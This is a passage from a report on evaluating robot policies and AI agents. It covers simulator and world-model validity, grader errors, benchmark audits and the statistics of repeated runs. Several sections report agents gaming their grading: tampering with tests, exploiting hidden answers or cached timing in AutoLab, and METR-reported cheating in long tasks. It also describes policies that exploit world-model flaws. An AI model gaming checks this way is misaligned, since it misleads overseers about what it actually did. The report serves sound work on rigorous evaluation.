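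An $r$ of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Li, Hsu and colleagues identify two weaknesses of $r$. A simulator can rank every policy correctly and still get a lower $r$ because the relationship is curved. And if all the policies perform about equally well in reality, small chance differences can change $r$ a lot.

They therefore introduced the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV). For each pair of policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order, the violation $V_{ij}$ is the difference between their real success rates, $|R_i - R_j|$. For pairs in the right order, it is zero. The measure takes each policy's worst violation and averages over all $N$ policies:

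$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j V_{ij}$$

Lower is better. Suppose three policies get these success rates:

| Policy | In reality | In simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% |
| B | 50% | 65% |
| C | 40% | 20% |

The Pearson correlation is about 0.69. The simulator misorders only A and B, whose real success rates differ by 0.20. The worst violations are therefore 0.20 for A, 0.20 for B and zero for C, so the MMRV is $0.40/3 \approx 0.13$. A developer who trusted the simulator would choose B, whose real success rate is 20 percentage points lower than A's.

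If A's real success rate were only 52%, the simulator would still pick the wrong policy, but $r$ would rise to 0.97 and the MMRV would fall to 0.013. The low MMRV is reasonable, since choosing B would lower the real success rate by only two points. Neither measure directly shows whether the simulator found the best policy, so researchers should also publish the scores for each policy.

A simulator that agrees with physical trials for one set of policies may not agree for another. AutoEval (Zhou et al.) compared SIMPLER with physical trials and found that it sometimes matched them well, for example on opening a drawer. But the policy Open-$\pi_0$ often succeeded at putting a real eggplant in the sink and did very poorly at the same task in simulation. If the simulator had made the task harder by the same amount for every policy, their ranking would not have changed, but an unrealistic image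 or simulated contact may confuse one policy and hardly affect another.

### What the newer correlations compare

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to a wider range of tasks. It came out in April and appeared at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July. Its 120 picking and placing tasks test skills such as recognising colours, counting and stacking. The researchers tested five policies, all fine-tuned on recordings from a real Franka arm, with ten runs per task.

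None of the five models did well. $\pi_{0.5}$ led with 28.0%, followed by $\pi_0$-FAST with 15.5%, and the other three scored below 8%. These scores leave plenty of room for improvement, unlike those on LIBERO. A simulator also makes it easy to change one condition at a time. On two simple tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 85% of runs with the external camera moved but only 60% with the wrist camera moved. A laboratory with a similar robot might therefore check the wrist camera first.

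The team compared the simulation ranking with RoboArena's ranking from physical trials. Four of the five policies appeared in both tests, and their order was identical. The Spearman correlation, which is the Pearson correlation calculated from ranks instead of scores, was therefore 1.00. The Pearson correlation of the scores themselves was 0.68. The ranks are the fairer comparison because RoboArena doesn't give success rates.

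A perfect match is encouraging, but a random ranking of four policies would match one time in 24. The policies also differed greatly, with the top one's simulated success rate nearly twice that of the next and more than five times that of either of the other two. Developers often need to compare two versions of one policy that differ by a few points, and this result is little evidence of whether RoboLab could do that. The team has not yet checked whether the two tests agree on individual tasks.

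X2Real's headline result is a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real results across eight tasks. X Square Robot ran one policy, Wall-OSS-0.5, fine-tuned only on real demonstrations, on all eight tasks in both settings. Each point in the correlation is a task, so the result shows how well the simulator predicts which tasks are difficult for this policy. It provides no direct evidence about whether the simulator can be used to identify the better of two policies.

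The 0.84 is also for partial progress, and the correlation for full success was 0.74. On the five easier tasks alone it was 0.99 for progress and 0.96 for success, so most of the disagreement came from the three that need precision. In one of these, the robot had to place a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf, and it succeeded in 70% of real runs and no simulated ones. After a failed attempt in simulation, the legs of the glasses might fold, leaving the policy in a situation it hadn't learned to handle.

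Different behaviour can also produce similar scores. The policy put a spoon in a bowl in every real run and 80% of simulated ones. But the real robot picked up the spoon on its first try, while the simulated robot needed repeated attempts in nearly every run. In the example the company describes, it took about ten. A shorter time limit could have turned many of the simulated successes into failures.

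The correlation is also hard to apply to X2Real's main results. It came from eight tasks that the company built as close copies of a real test site, and the policy had never seen simulated data. For the main benchmark, the company fine-tuned four policies on demonstrations that people and software had recorded in the simulator. It kept the training scenes separate from the test scenes, and its own best model succeeded in 53.9% of runs in conditions like those in training and 34.3% in more varied ones. This separation makes memorisation less useful than in LIBERO, but the policies could still have learned the simulator's physics.

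### Learned video models as simulators

Building a realistic scene for a conventional simulator can take about an hour, even with software that reconstructs it from video. A *world model* can avoid much of this work. Here the term means a video generator trained on robot recordings to predict what the camera will see after each action. The researcher provides a starting image, the policy chooses an action, and the world model generates the next few frames. The policy responds to those frames, and the loop continues until a person or another model judges whether the task succeeded.

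This approach might eventually help with cloth and liquids, because the model learns how they move from video rather than from an explicit formula. But the model can also learn these movements incorrectly. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* that their system preserved the relative ranking of policies and closely reproduced the arm's movements, but that realistic interaction with objects remained difficult. This is a serious limitation because a task's success often depends on the gripper's contact with an object.

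Errors can also build up, since each generated image becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose a real gripper would miss a mug by a centimetre, but the video shows it closing around the handle. From then on, the policy is responding to a situation that would never have occurred, and it may complete the task.

A convincing video can therefore be a poor test. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, compared seven video models on eight kinds of task, using matching recordings from real robots. Human reviewers gave each generated run a score from 0 to 3:

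| Score | Task outcome matches reality? | Quality of the video |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | High |
| 2 | Yes | Low |
| 1 | No | High |
| 0 | No | Low |

Videos that show the right outcome rank above better-looking videos that show the wrong one. The study found that a model's usefulness depended more on following the robot's actions accurately over a long run than on looking realistic for a few frames.

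The study's 324,000 simulated "rollouts" are short segments. A complete run contains 20 to 30 of them, so the study includes roughly 11,000 to 16,000 complete runs, which is still a large number. The real policy recordings came from saved versions of a single family of policies, GigaBrain, so the results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar policies.

*RoboWorld* (2026) ran a more demanding test. It took starting images from RoboArena, ran eight policies inside a world model, and had GPT-4o score the videos. The resulting ranking closely matched the real leaderboard, and the agreement improved with more trials. The evaluation took 100 hours of computation on an H100, a powerful AI processor, which makes it attractive to laboratories without dozens of robot operators.

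Other high correlations come from easier comparisons. *RoboScape* (2025) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.953, but it compares the video model with a conventional simulator, not with a physical robot. The policies it tested were also all versions of a single policy, saved at different stages of training on one lifting task. Early and late versions can differ greatly, which makes them easier to rank than two fully trained policies.

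*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) used physical robots and found strong correlations between simulated and real scores on all four of its tasks. For each task, the researchers chose 20 starting positions from the range in the world model's training data, so the results don't show how well it handles unfamiliar scenes. The simulated scores were slightly higher than the real ones. The researchers argue that this bias is harmless if a policy that is clearly better in simulation is also likely to be better in reality. This condition holds if the bias is about equal for every policy, an assumption that failed for SIMPLER and Open-$\pi_0$.

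The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the model. For instance, a policy might push a drawer in a way that opens it in the world model but would leave a real drawer shut. Developers who repeatedly choose the version that scores best in the world model could unknowingly select policies that exploit such errors. Another survey, *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), still calls testing on hardware the gold standard. A sensible compromise is to use the world model to discard clearly weak policies and test the rest on a robot.

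### The simulator's version

Software updates change simulators, much as wear changes physical test sites. The log that BEHAVIOR's organisers kept for their 2026 competition shows how many parts of a test an update can affect.

In July the organisers told entrants to replace version 3.9.0 with 3.9.2. They also corrected the depth videos in the demonstration data and the recorded velocity of the robot's base. In August they corrected velocities for the arms, grippers and trunk, and fixed room loading so that each test used exactly the rooms its task specified. A team that downloaded the demonstrations in June would therefore have trained its policy on different data from a team that downloaded them in September.

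The September changes affected how tests were run and scored. The organisers fixed how the simulator tracks whether a light is on or off, which could matter in any task with a light in its goal conditions. They also fixed errors in resets, task set-up and scoring that could arise when several scenes ran at once. A setting called tiled rendering made tests faster but added visual flaws that a policy might not have seen in training. The organisers advised against using it and ruled it out for the final tests.

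The log gives no before-and-after scores, so it doesn't show whether, or by how much, each of these changes affected results. After extensive testing, the organisers reported that physics, images and policy performance were consistent between versions 3.9.2 and 3.9.3, and they accepted results from both. They still chose a single release, 3.9.3-post1, for the final hidden tests. Anyone comparing simulated scores from different papers needs to know the simulator's version, the rendering settings and the date of the training data.

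## Errors and shortcuts in automatic grading

When a run ends, a grader decides whether the agent did the task. People can't watch thousands of runs, so in most interactive benchmarks the grader is a program or an AI model. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) say a benchmark has *outcome validity* if a pass means the task was done and a fail means it wasn't. A grader can therefore make two kinds of error, a false pass and a false fail. Outcome validity is separate from task validity, which is whether success requires the intended ability.

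### What each kind of grader can miss

A final-state check compares the environment with the expected result, as τ-bench does with its database, and misses anything outside that comparison. OSWorld's checks cover only what is relevant to each task, so an agent could fill in the right spreadsheet cell, delete an unrelated file and still pass. A final-state check also doesn't measure how well the agent did the job. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) rated every successful robot run by hand as high, medium or low quality, and found large differences in quality between policies with similar success rates.

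Benchmarks for coding agents run software tests on the finished program, but a test covers only the inputs its writer thought of. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix 500 real issues in open-source software. One fix had to send a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail if the password were stored as a number.

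A grader that compares answers with a reference can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Suppose the task is to find out when a museum closes, and the reference answer is "5 pm". A grader that requires an exact match would reject "17:00", while one that searches for the phrase would accept "it does not close at 5 pm".

A language or vision model can judge runs that are hard to check with code, but it may overlook part of the request. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that one of the models tested often made this mistake. If a user asks for the nearest car park and the agent picks one further away, the judge may accept it.

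People also miss errors, such as a wrong date on a booking confirmation. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), people judged web-agent runs before seeing an AI judge's reasoning. After seeing it, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues audited benchmarks that AI companies were using to support public claims. They gathered the benchmarks that eight leading companies reported with new models between January 2024 and March 2025, added award-winning benchmarks from academic conferences, and selected 17 that test agents. They wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist based on earlier fault reports, good practice in software testing and their own experience. They applied it to ten of the 17, chosen for popularity and range, and ran experiments to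 measure the faults they found.

Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults in outcome validity, seven in task validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. The table lists the main new faults.

| Benchmark | Fault | Reported effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes tasks that are meant to be impossible | 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | Agents can interfere with the tests | Up to 100 points too high |
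| KernelBench (fast code for AI processors) | The tests vary too few features of the input | 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching, and a model judge that accepts empty answers | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Live websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

The τ-bench figure is the score of an agent that returns only empty responses, which beat an agent based on GPT-4o. An agent that looks up a ticket and refuses to change it because the airline's rules forbid it would earn the same passes legitimately, so its score would not be inflated by 38 points. The SWE-Lancer figure is what an agent could gain, and doesn't show that any published score was obtained this way.

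The KernelBench figure is stronger evidence of inflated results, because the researchers re-examined code that an AI system had produced. The OSWorld figure is probably close to the most an agent could lose. Changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks, or 28%, so an agent would lose 28 points only if it could otherwise have passed all 13.

Running an agent that does nothing is an easy test, and it would have exposed the τ-bench fault before release. Only one of the ten benchmarks, GAIA, reported a result for any trivial system. Sierra has since corrected some τ-bench tasks, so some of the faults found in the audit may be gone.

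To show that the checklist could improve a benchmark, Zhu and colleagues applied it to CVE-Bench, which some of them had helped build. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. One check treated an entry in a database log as proof of a successful attack, but the entry could also appear when the attack failed. Agents passed another check so consistently in trial runs that the team suspected a bug, and found one that let agents pass without carrying out the attack. The repairs reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, which cybersecurity experts confirmed. But the team had inside knowledge of the benchmark, so outside auditors using the same checklist might find fewer faults.

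### The audit of AutoLab

One task in AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering problems, asks for a sorting procedure that uses as few comparisons as possible. In one run, an agent submitted a published solution, which was correct and earned full marks. The run didn't show that the agent could search for one itself.

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term *protocol validity* for the requirement that success depend on the intended ability, given everything the agent can see and change. Their audit checks, in order, whether the test exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the score was misleading as a result.

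Twenty-four of AutoLab's 36 tasks had a fault that could make the score a poor measure of the intended ability. In eight of these, the agent could access hidden state, information that the test should have withheld, such as the correct labels for the test data. In eleven, the fault was in the evaluation pipeline, the code that runs and scores the agent's work. Several of these tasks measured a program's speed by timing it repeatedly on the same data, so a program could save time by reusing earlier work. Of the remaining five, four had answers that were already public and one had test data with a predictable structure.

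The paper's summary reports "exposures and reward hacking" in 66.7% of AutoLab tasks. The detailed audit found weaknesses in these 24 tasks, but it shows an agent benefiting from a weakness in far fewer of them. In one task, the agent had access to the expected results but wrote a genuine solution without using them. It also wrote a genuine sorting program for one of the faulty speed tests. Shao and colleagues give no AutoLab scores from before and after a repair, so the audit doesn't show how much the faults raised scores.

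The audit was itself partly automatic, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. In a test on 53 hand-labelled runs from a different benchmark, GPT-5.5 flagged 31 runs, of which 29 were real cases of copying from a source, and it missed nine other cases. The researchers didn't report a similar check for AutoLab.

Proposed repairs include keeping test data and answers in a separate grading environment that the agent can't reach. Speed tests should use new secret inputs for every trial, clear anything stored from the previous one, and check the whole output. Benchmark developers should also replace problems whose answers have been published with new versions.

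### Why agents make a grading fault worse

If the answer key for a fixed question set contains a mistake, every model that answers that question correctly usually loses one point. A model is given only the question, so it has little chance of finding the mistake and no chance to look for others. But an agent may be able to inspect files, try an action, see how the score changes and try again. Any action that raises the score then effectively becomes part of the task, whether or not the designer intended it.

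An agent that makes enough attempts is likely to find even a shortcut it rarely finds in a single attempt. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of finding a shortcut in each independent attempt. Over 100 attempts, its chance of finding the shortcut at least once is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. If the developer keeps the attempt with the highest score, that attempt is likely to be one that used the shortcut.

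METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, found that agents had cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more. This figure appears in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) and in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), which summarises an earlier METR report. These tasks were hard, so the share may be lower on easier ones.

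Errors in a grader can spread to an agent trained with it, because training reinforces whatever the grader rewards. Wang and colleagues trained the same phone agent with four graders, and the most accurate grader produced the agent with the highest success rate. That grader, a rule-based checker with 94.6% accuracy, produced an agent that succeeded on 54.6% of a set of easy tasks. Agents trained with the other three graders, which were model judges with 88.8% to 92.2% accuracy, succeeded on 39.9% to 45.4%. The comparison covered only one agent in one environment.

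A score can be misleading even when the agent does nothing clever. Shao and colleagues describe a run in which the agent had to summarise a book chapter. It read the chapter, then stopped without submitting anything, and received full marks.

A benchmark that passed an audit last year may no longer be sound. Shao and colleagues recommend a new audit after any change to the tasks, agents, harness or scoring. A stronger agent can find a shortcut that earlier agents missed, even in an unchanged benchmark. A new harness can give agents access to files that the old one blocked. A repair can also introduce errors, as when a stricter test meant to stop false passes starts to reject correct solutions.

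AI models can do some of this auditing. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used them to audit the 102 tasks of ScienceAgentBench, and they helped find 12 defects that the benchmark's developers confirmed. Some of these defects made a task impossible or caused the grader to reject correct solutions.

### How well model judges agree with people

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of runs on which a judge and a person give the same verdict. This can be misleading when most runs have the same outcome. If 90% of runs fail, a judge that fails every run will agree with people 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

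$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side says "success". The judge that always says "fail" gets a κ of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

*OSCAR* (2026) compared a vision-language model's grades with human labels on 100 videos of real robot runs, half of them successes. The two agreed on 78 videos. Chance agreement on this balanced sample is 50%, so κ is $(0.78 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.56$. The model passed only 10% of the failures but missed about a third of the successes, so it would make most policies look worse than they are.

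Rosset and colleagues tested three judges of web agents: the one supplied with the WebVoyager benchmark, the later WebJudge, and their own Universal Verifier. For phone agents, *iPrefBench* (2026) tested a judge that follows a detailed list of criteria.

| Study | Runs | Judge | Same verdict as people | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 931 by phone agents | 30 combinations of model and method | 76–91% | – |
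| Rosset and colleagues | 106 by a web agent | WebVoyager's judge | 48% | 0.13 |
| Rosset and colleagues | 106 by a web agent | WebJudge | 64% | 0.26 |
| Rosset and colleagues | 106 by a web agent | Universal Verifier | 88% | 0.58 |
| *iPrefBench* | 100 by phone agents | Model with detailed criteria | 97% | 0.94 |
| *OSCAR* | 100 by real robots | Vision-language model | 78% | 0.56 |

Human graders also disagree with each other sometimes. In the phone-agent study by Wang and colleagues, two people gave the same verdict on 88.4% of runs on average. The best automatic judges matched the final human labels about that often, and the worst matched them clearly less often.

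A judge's accuracy in one study may not carry over to another. An earlier version of WebVoyager's judge agreed with people on 85.3% of its own benchmark's tasks, far above the 48% in the table, which comes from Rosset and colleagues' test on runs by a different agent on a different benchmark. Judges of robot tasks have the same problem. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a judge that averaged 95.2% accuracy across successes and failures on a familiar type of robot. On videos from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, it was slightly worse at telling successes from failures than the model had been before this training.

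Rosset and colleagues say that the Universal Verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other (κ of 0.53–0.57). But its κ with annotators was only 0.39 before they saw its verdict, and rose to 0.63 after they read its reasoning. Its reasoning may have helped annotators notice real mistakes, but their judgments after reading it are no longer an independent check on the verifier.

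Different judge models can also make opposite errors. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 30 of the 48 errors were successful runs marked as failures, while with Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of the 78 were failed runs marked as successes. Switching judges could therefore make a benchmark much easier to pass.

### Do the errors cancel out?

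It is hard to argue that faults are rare in agent benchmarks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to audit tasks and found critical issues in over 25.7% of them. The scores could still be trusted if false passes and false fails balanced each other.

The second claim is more plausible, because many faults do lower scores. In the same study, removing the faulty tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. But if the auditor was more likely to find fault with hard tasks, some of this increase might have come from removing hard tasks whose grading was sound.

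But errors that cancel for one agent may not cancel for another. Let $p$ be an agent's true success rate, $a$ the share of its failed runs that the grader passes, and $b$ the share of its successful runs that the grader fails. The reported success rate is

$$p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 20%, an agent that truly succeeds 50% of the time scores 50%, and one that succeeds 70% of the time scores 62%. The errors cancel for the first agent, but the second agent's lead shrinks from 20 points to 12. In general, when two agents face the same error rates, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by $1-a-b$. Their order stays the same, but the difference is harder to detect.

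Real judges produce this effect. WebVoyager's judge scored Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model, at 74.6% success and an agent based on GPT-5 at 90.6%. The Universal Verifier scored the same runs at 37.9% and 71.0%. Both ranked the GPT-5 agent first, but its lead was 16 points under WebVoyager's judge and 33 under the Universal Verifier. The true success rates may well lie between the two sets of figures, because the Universal Verifier tends to miss successes.

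Rankings change when grading error rates differ enough between agents. Yu and colleagues wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 19.78% of them. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place, while the second-place agent lost only 12 points and moved to first. A language model wrote the new tests, so some rejected patches may have been acceptable, although the researchers tried to remove tests that demanded one particular solution. An earlier project, *UTBoost* (2025), added far fewer tests and still changed 24.4% of the rankings on SWE-bench Verified and 40.9% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench.

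Even a fall from first to fifth may mean little, because the agents' scores were so close to begin with. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared neighbouring entries in the top thirty on SWE-bench Verified and found that none of the 29 differences was statistically significant. A fall of 16.6 points in the success rate, however, is substantial.

The choice of judge can move entries further, by up to 13 places in a list of 24 in a study by Wang and colleagues. The list paired each of four agents with each of six benchmarks, so some of the movement came from comparing results on different tasks. The most accurate judge ranked the entries almost as humans did, with a correlation of 0.97.

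A deliberate grading rule can affect a score as much as an error can. METR estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds about half the time. GPT-5.4's result was about 5.7 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and about 13 hours when it counted cheating as success, gentic.news reports. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours with cheating counted as failure, so GPT-5.4 is far behind under that rule. It moves ahead only if its cheating counts as success and any cheating by Claude does not.

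## How many runs a comparison needs and what they cost

Suppose a robot puts a mug on a coaster in seven of ten runs. Its true success rate, the share it would achieve over an endless series of such runs, could easily be 50% or 85%. A 95% *confidence interval* gives a range for the true rate, using a method that captures it in about 95% of experiments. The Wilson interval works well even with few runs. For an observed success rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent runs, with $z = 1.96$, it is

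$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For seven successes in ten runs, this gives a true success rate of about 40% to 89%. A robot that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate of 28%.

Comparisons of software agents are also uncertain when each agent gets only a few runs. On The Last Ones, AISI's smaller simulated company network, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. The 95% confidence intervals for their success rates are about 11–60% and 31–83%, so these attempts alone don't show that the later version is better.

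Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many runs. NVIDIA calculates that 1,030 runs give a margin of about two percentage points either way for a policy that succeeds roughly 90% of the time. It also says that most published robot benchmarks use too few runs to show a statistically significant difference between two policies.

### Telling two policies apart

The *power* of a test is the probability that it will detect a real difference. To detect a difference between true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80% power, while keeping the risk of a false alarm at 5%, each policy needs about

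$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs, where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates.

| True success rates | Runs needed per policy |
|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 32 |
| 60% and 80% | 82 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,471 |

In robotics papers, researchers commonly run each policy ten times. With so few runs, a policy with a true success rate of 60% would match or beat one with a true rate of 70% about 40% of the time.

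The 2025 BEHAVIOR competition used far more runs than that, but it still couldn't establish which of its top two entries was more likely to complete a task. It tested each entry on 500 held-out cases, ten for each of 50 tasks. The success rates on the leaderboard correspond to 62 successes (12.4%) for Robot Learning Collective, an independent team, and 57 (11.4%) for Comet, from NVIDIA Research, with confidence intervals of about 10–16% and 9–14%. Comet had the higher success rate on the public cases. If the true rates were 12.4% and 11.4%, confirming the difference would take about 16,500 runs per team.

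The gap in Q-score, which decides the ranking, was also small (0.260 against 0.251), and the leaderboard gives no margins of error. The 2026 competition used 100 tasks with 20 held-out cases each, according to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which describes the second-placed entry. That makes 2,000 runs per entry, which roughly halves the margin of error at any given success rate.

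### Why repeats of one task count for less

Runs of the same task tend to give similar results because they share that task's difficulty. If a robot can't open a cupboard because its gripper is too wide for the handle, nineteen more runs would confirm this but show little about whether the robot can load a dishwasher. A tester who counts each run as independent evidence will be too confident about how well the robot does household work in general.

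Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. Suppose a test has $M$ randomly chosen tasks with $N$ runs each, and $\rho$ is the agent's true success rate on a task. The variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{MN}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of $\rho$ between tasks, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tasks. Running the same tasks more times reduces only the second term, while adding tasks reduces both.

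In a simulated example, an agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each and succeeds 48% of the time. The standard error, a measure of how far the average typically lies from the truth, is 7.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 34–63%. Wrongly treating the 400 runs as independent would give a standard error of only 2.5 points and an interval of about 43–53%.

If true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, as the example assumes, the formula gives an expected standard error of 6.8 points for 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Running each task 100 times would lower it only to 6.5, but spreading the original 400 runs over 100 tasks would lower it to 3.5. When runs are expensive, a tester who wants to know about a broad type of work should usually add tasks before adding repeats.

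If the question is only how well an agent does on the tasks in the benchmark, the first term disappears. The BEHAVIOR interval of 10–16% is too narrow for household tasks in general. It is slightly too wide for those 50 tasks, because every task gets exactly ten runs and easy tasks can't get extra runs by chance. Even so, the order of the top two would remain uncertain. If each team succeeded 80% of the time on a few tasks and never on the others, chance would still typically change the gap between them by about five successes, which was the winner's entire lead.

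### Many steps in a row

An agent that gets each of $m$ steps right with probability $p$ completes the task with probability $p^m$, if failures are independent and it can't recover from them. For a 20-step task, the agent succeeds 36% of the time when $p$ is 95% and 82% of the time when $p$ is 99%.

A long task can distinguish two policies in fewer runs than a single step can, because small differences in per-step success compound. If steps are independent, policies that succeed at each step 95% and 99% of the time complete a 20-step task about 36% and 82% of the time. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 17 runs per policy, compared with about 285 if only one step were tested. But if each step succeeds only 80% of the time, the policy completes the whole task about 1% of the time, and a few dozen runs would hardly distinguish it from one that never moves.

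Recovering from failed steps can greatly improve these figures. An agent that noticed every failed step and retried it once, with the same 95% chance of success, would complete all twenty steps 95% of the time. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that extra attempts helped greatly when GPT-6 Astra, given notes based on demonstrations, controlled the simulated robots in *RoboDojo*. On precision tasks, such as inserting a key, the model succeeded in 15% of 40 runs within the standard number of steps, and in 87.5% when the same runs could continue for up to ten times as many steps.

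But some failures can't be undone. In one run, a cup tipped over early and spilled its liquid. The agent put the cup upright and kept pouring, but it could no longer complete the task. The formula $p^m$ therefore helps show why long tasks are hard, but it is a poor way to predict an agent's score from its performance on separate steps.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average success rate of 50% could describe an agent that always does half its tasks or one that does every task half the time. Researchers use two measures to tell such agents apart. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If an agent succeeds $c$ times in $n$ attempts at a task, the standard estimates are

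$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts from $n$. A benchmark calculates these for each task and then averages over tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts and $k$ is 4. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts. Every choice includes a success, since the agent failed only twice, so pass@4 is 1.00. Only 15 of the choices contain four successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives 0.32 instead. Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

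The right measure depends on the job. A high pass@k may be enough for a programmer who can easily check each result, but a company that lets an agent change customers' bookings unsupervised needs a high pass^k.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims. Each model attempted each task 20 times, so its pass^20 is the share of tasks on which every attempt succeeded. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

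| Model | Average success | Tasks with 20 successes in 20 | Average success on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 46% |

Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 runs on 47.5% of tasks. If its average success rate of 66.5% had applied equally to every task, it would have done so on only about 0.03% of them, so its successes are highly concentrated in certain tasks. Kimi-K3's average is only nine points lower, but it succeeded in all 20 runs on little more than a third as many tasks. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.4% of tasks, so it can do most of them, but not reliably.

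Some of the inconsistency may come from mistakes by the language model that plays the customer. If those mistakes ruined 2% of conversations at random, a perfect agent's pass^20 would be about 67%. pass^k is more sensitive to such mistakes than an average because a single failed run out of 20 makes the whole task count as failed.

Repeated attempts can also show what training has changed. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on this kind of work. Average success rose by 4 to 15 points in each of the five business areas. But pass@5 and pass@20 did not improve by a statistically significant amount, which suggests that training mainly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already sometimes do. Training also made the model worse at some tasks. In banking support, the observed success rate rose on 69 tasks and fell on 28.

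Other kinds of agent have the same problem. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, pass@3 scores were two to three times as high as pass^3 scores. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also measures whether repeated runs follow similar paths and use similar amounts of time and money. A company might want both because they make an agent easier to audit and budget for.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many papers report only the average success rate, often from a single run per task, and rarely give the number of runs. The paper itself ran agents ten times on each of 500 tasks.

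### Getting more from each run

Testers can save runs by giving both policies the same tasks and starting scenes. Otherwise one policy may score higher because it happened to get easier cases. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses paired tests of this kind to compare the number of successes on each task under two settings. These tests can detect an improvement from one success to two on many tasks, even if the agent doesn't succeed every time.

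Testers can also stop early when the answer becomes clear, but they need a test designed for that. An ordinary significance test assumes the number of runs was fixed in advance. Applying it after every run and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false positives, because each check is another chance to get one.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a *sequential test* that avoids this problem. The tester first sets a maximum number of runs and an acceptable risk of a false alarm, such as 5%. The method divides that risk evenly over the possible stopping points. Before the experiment, a computer works out which combinations of successes would justify stopping at each point. After each pair of runs, the tester looks up the current totals and declares a winner or continues.

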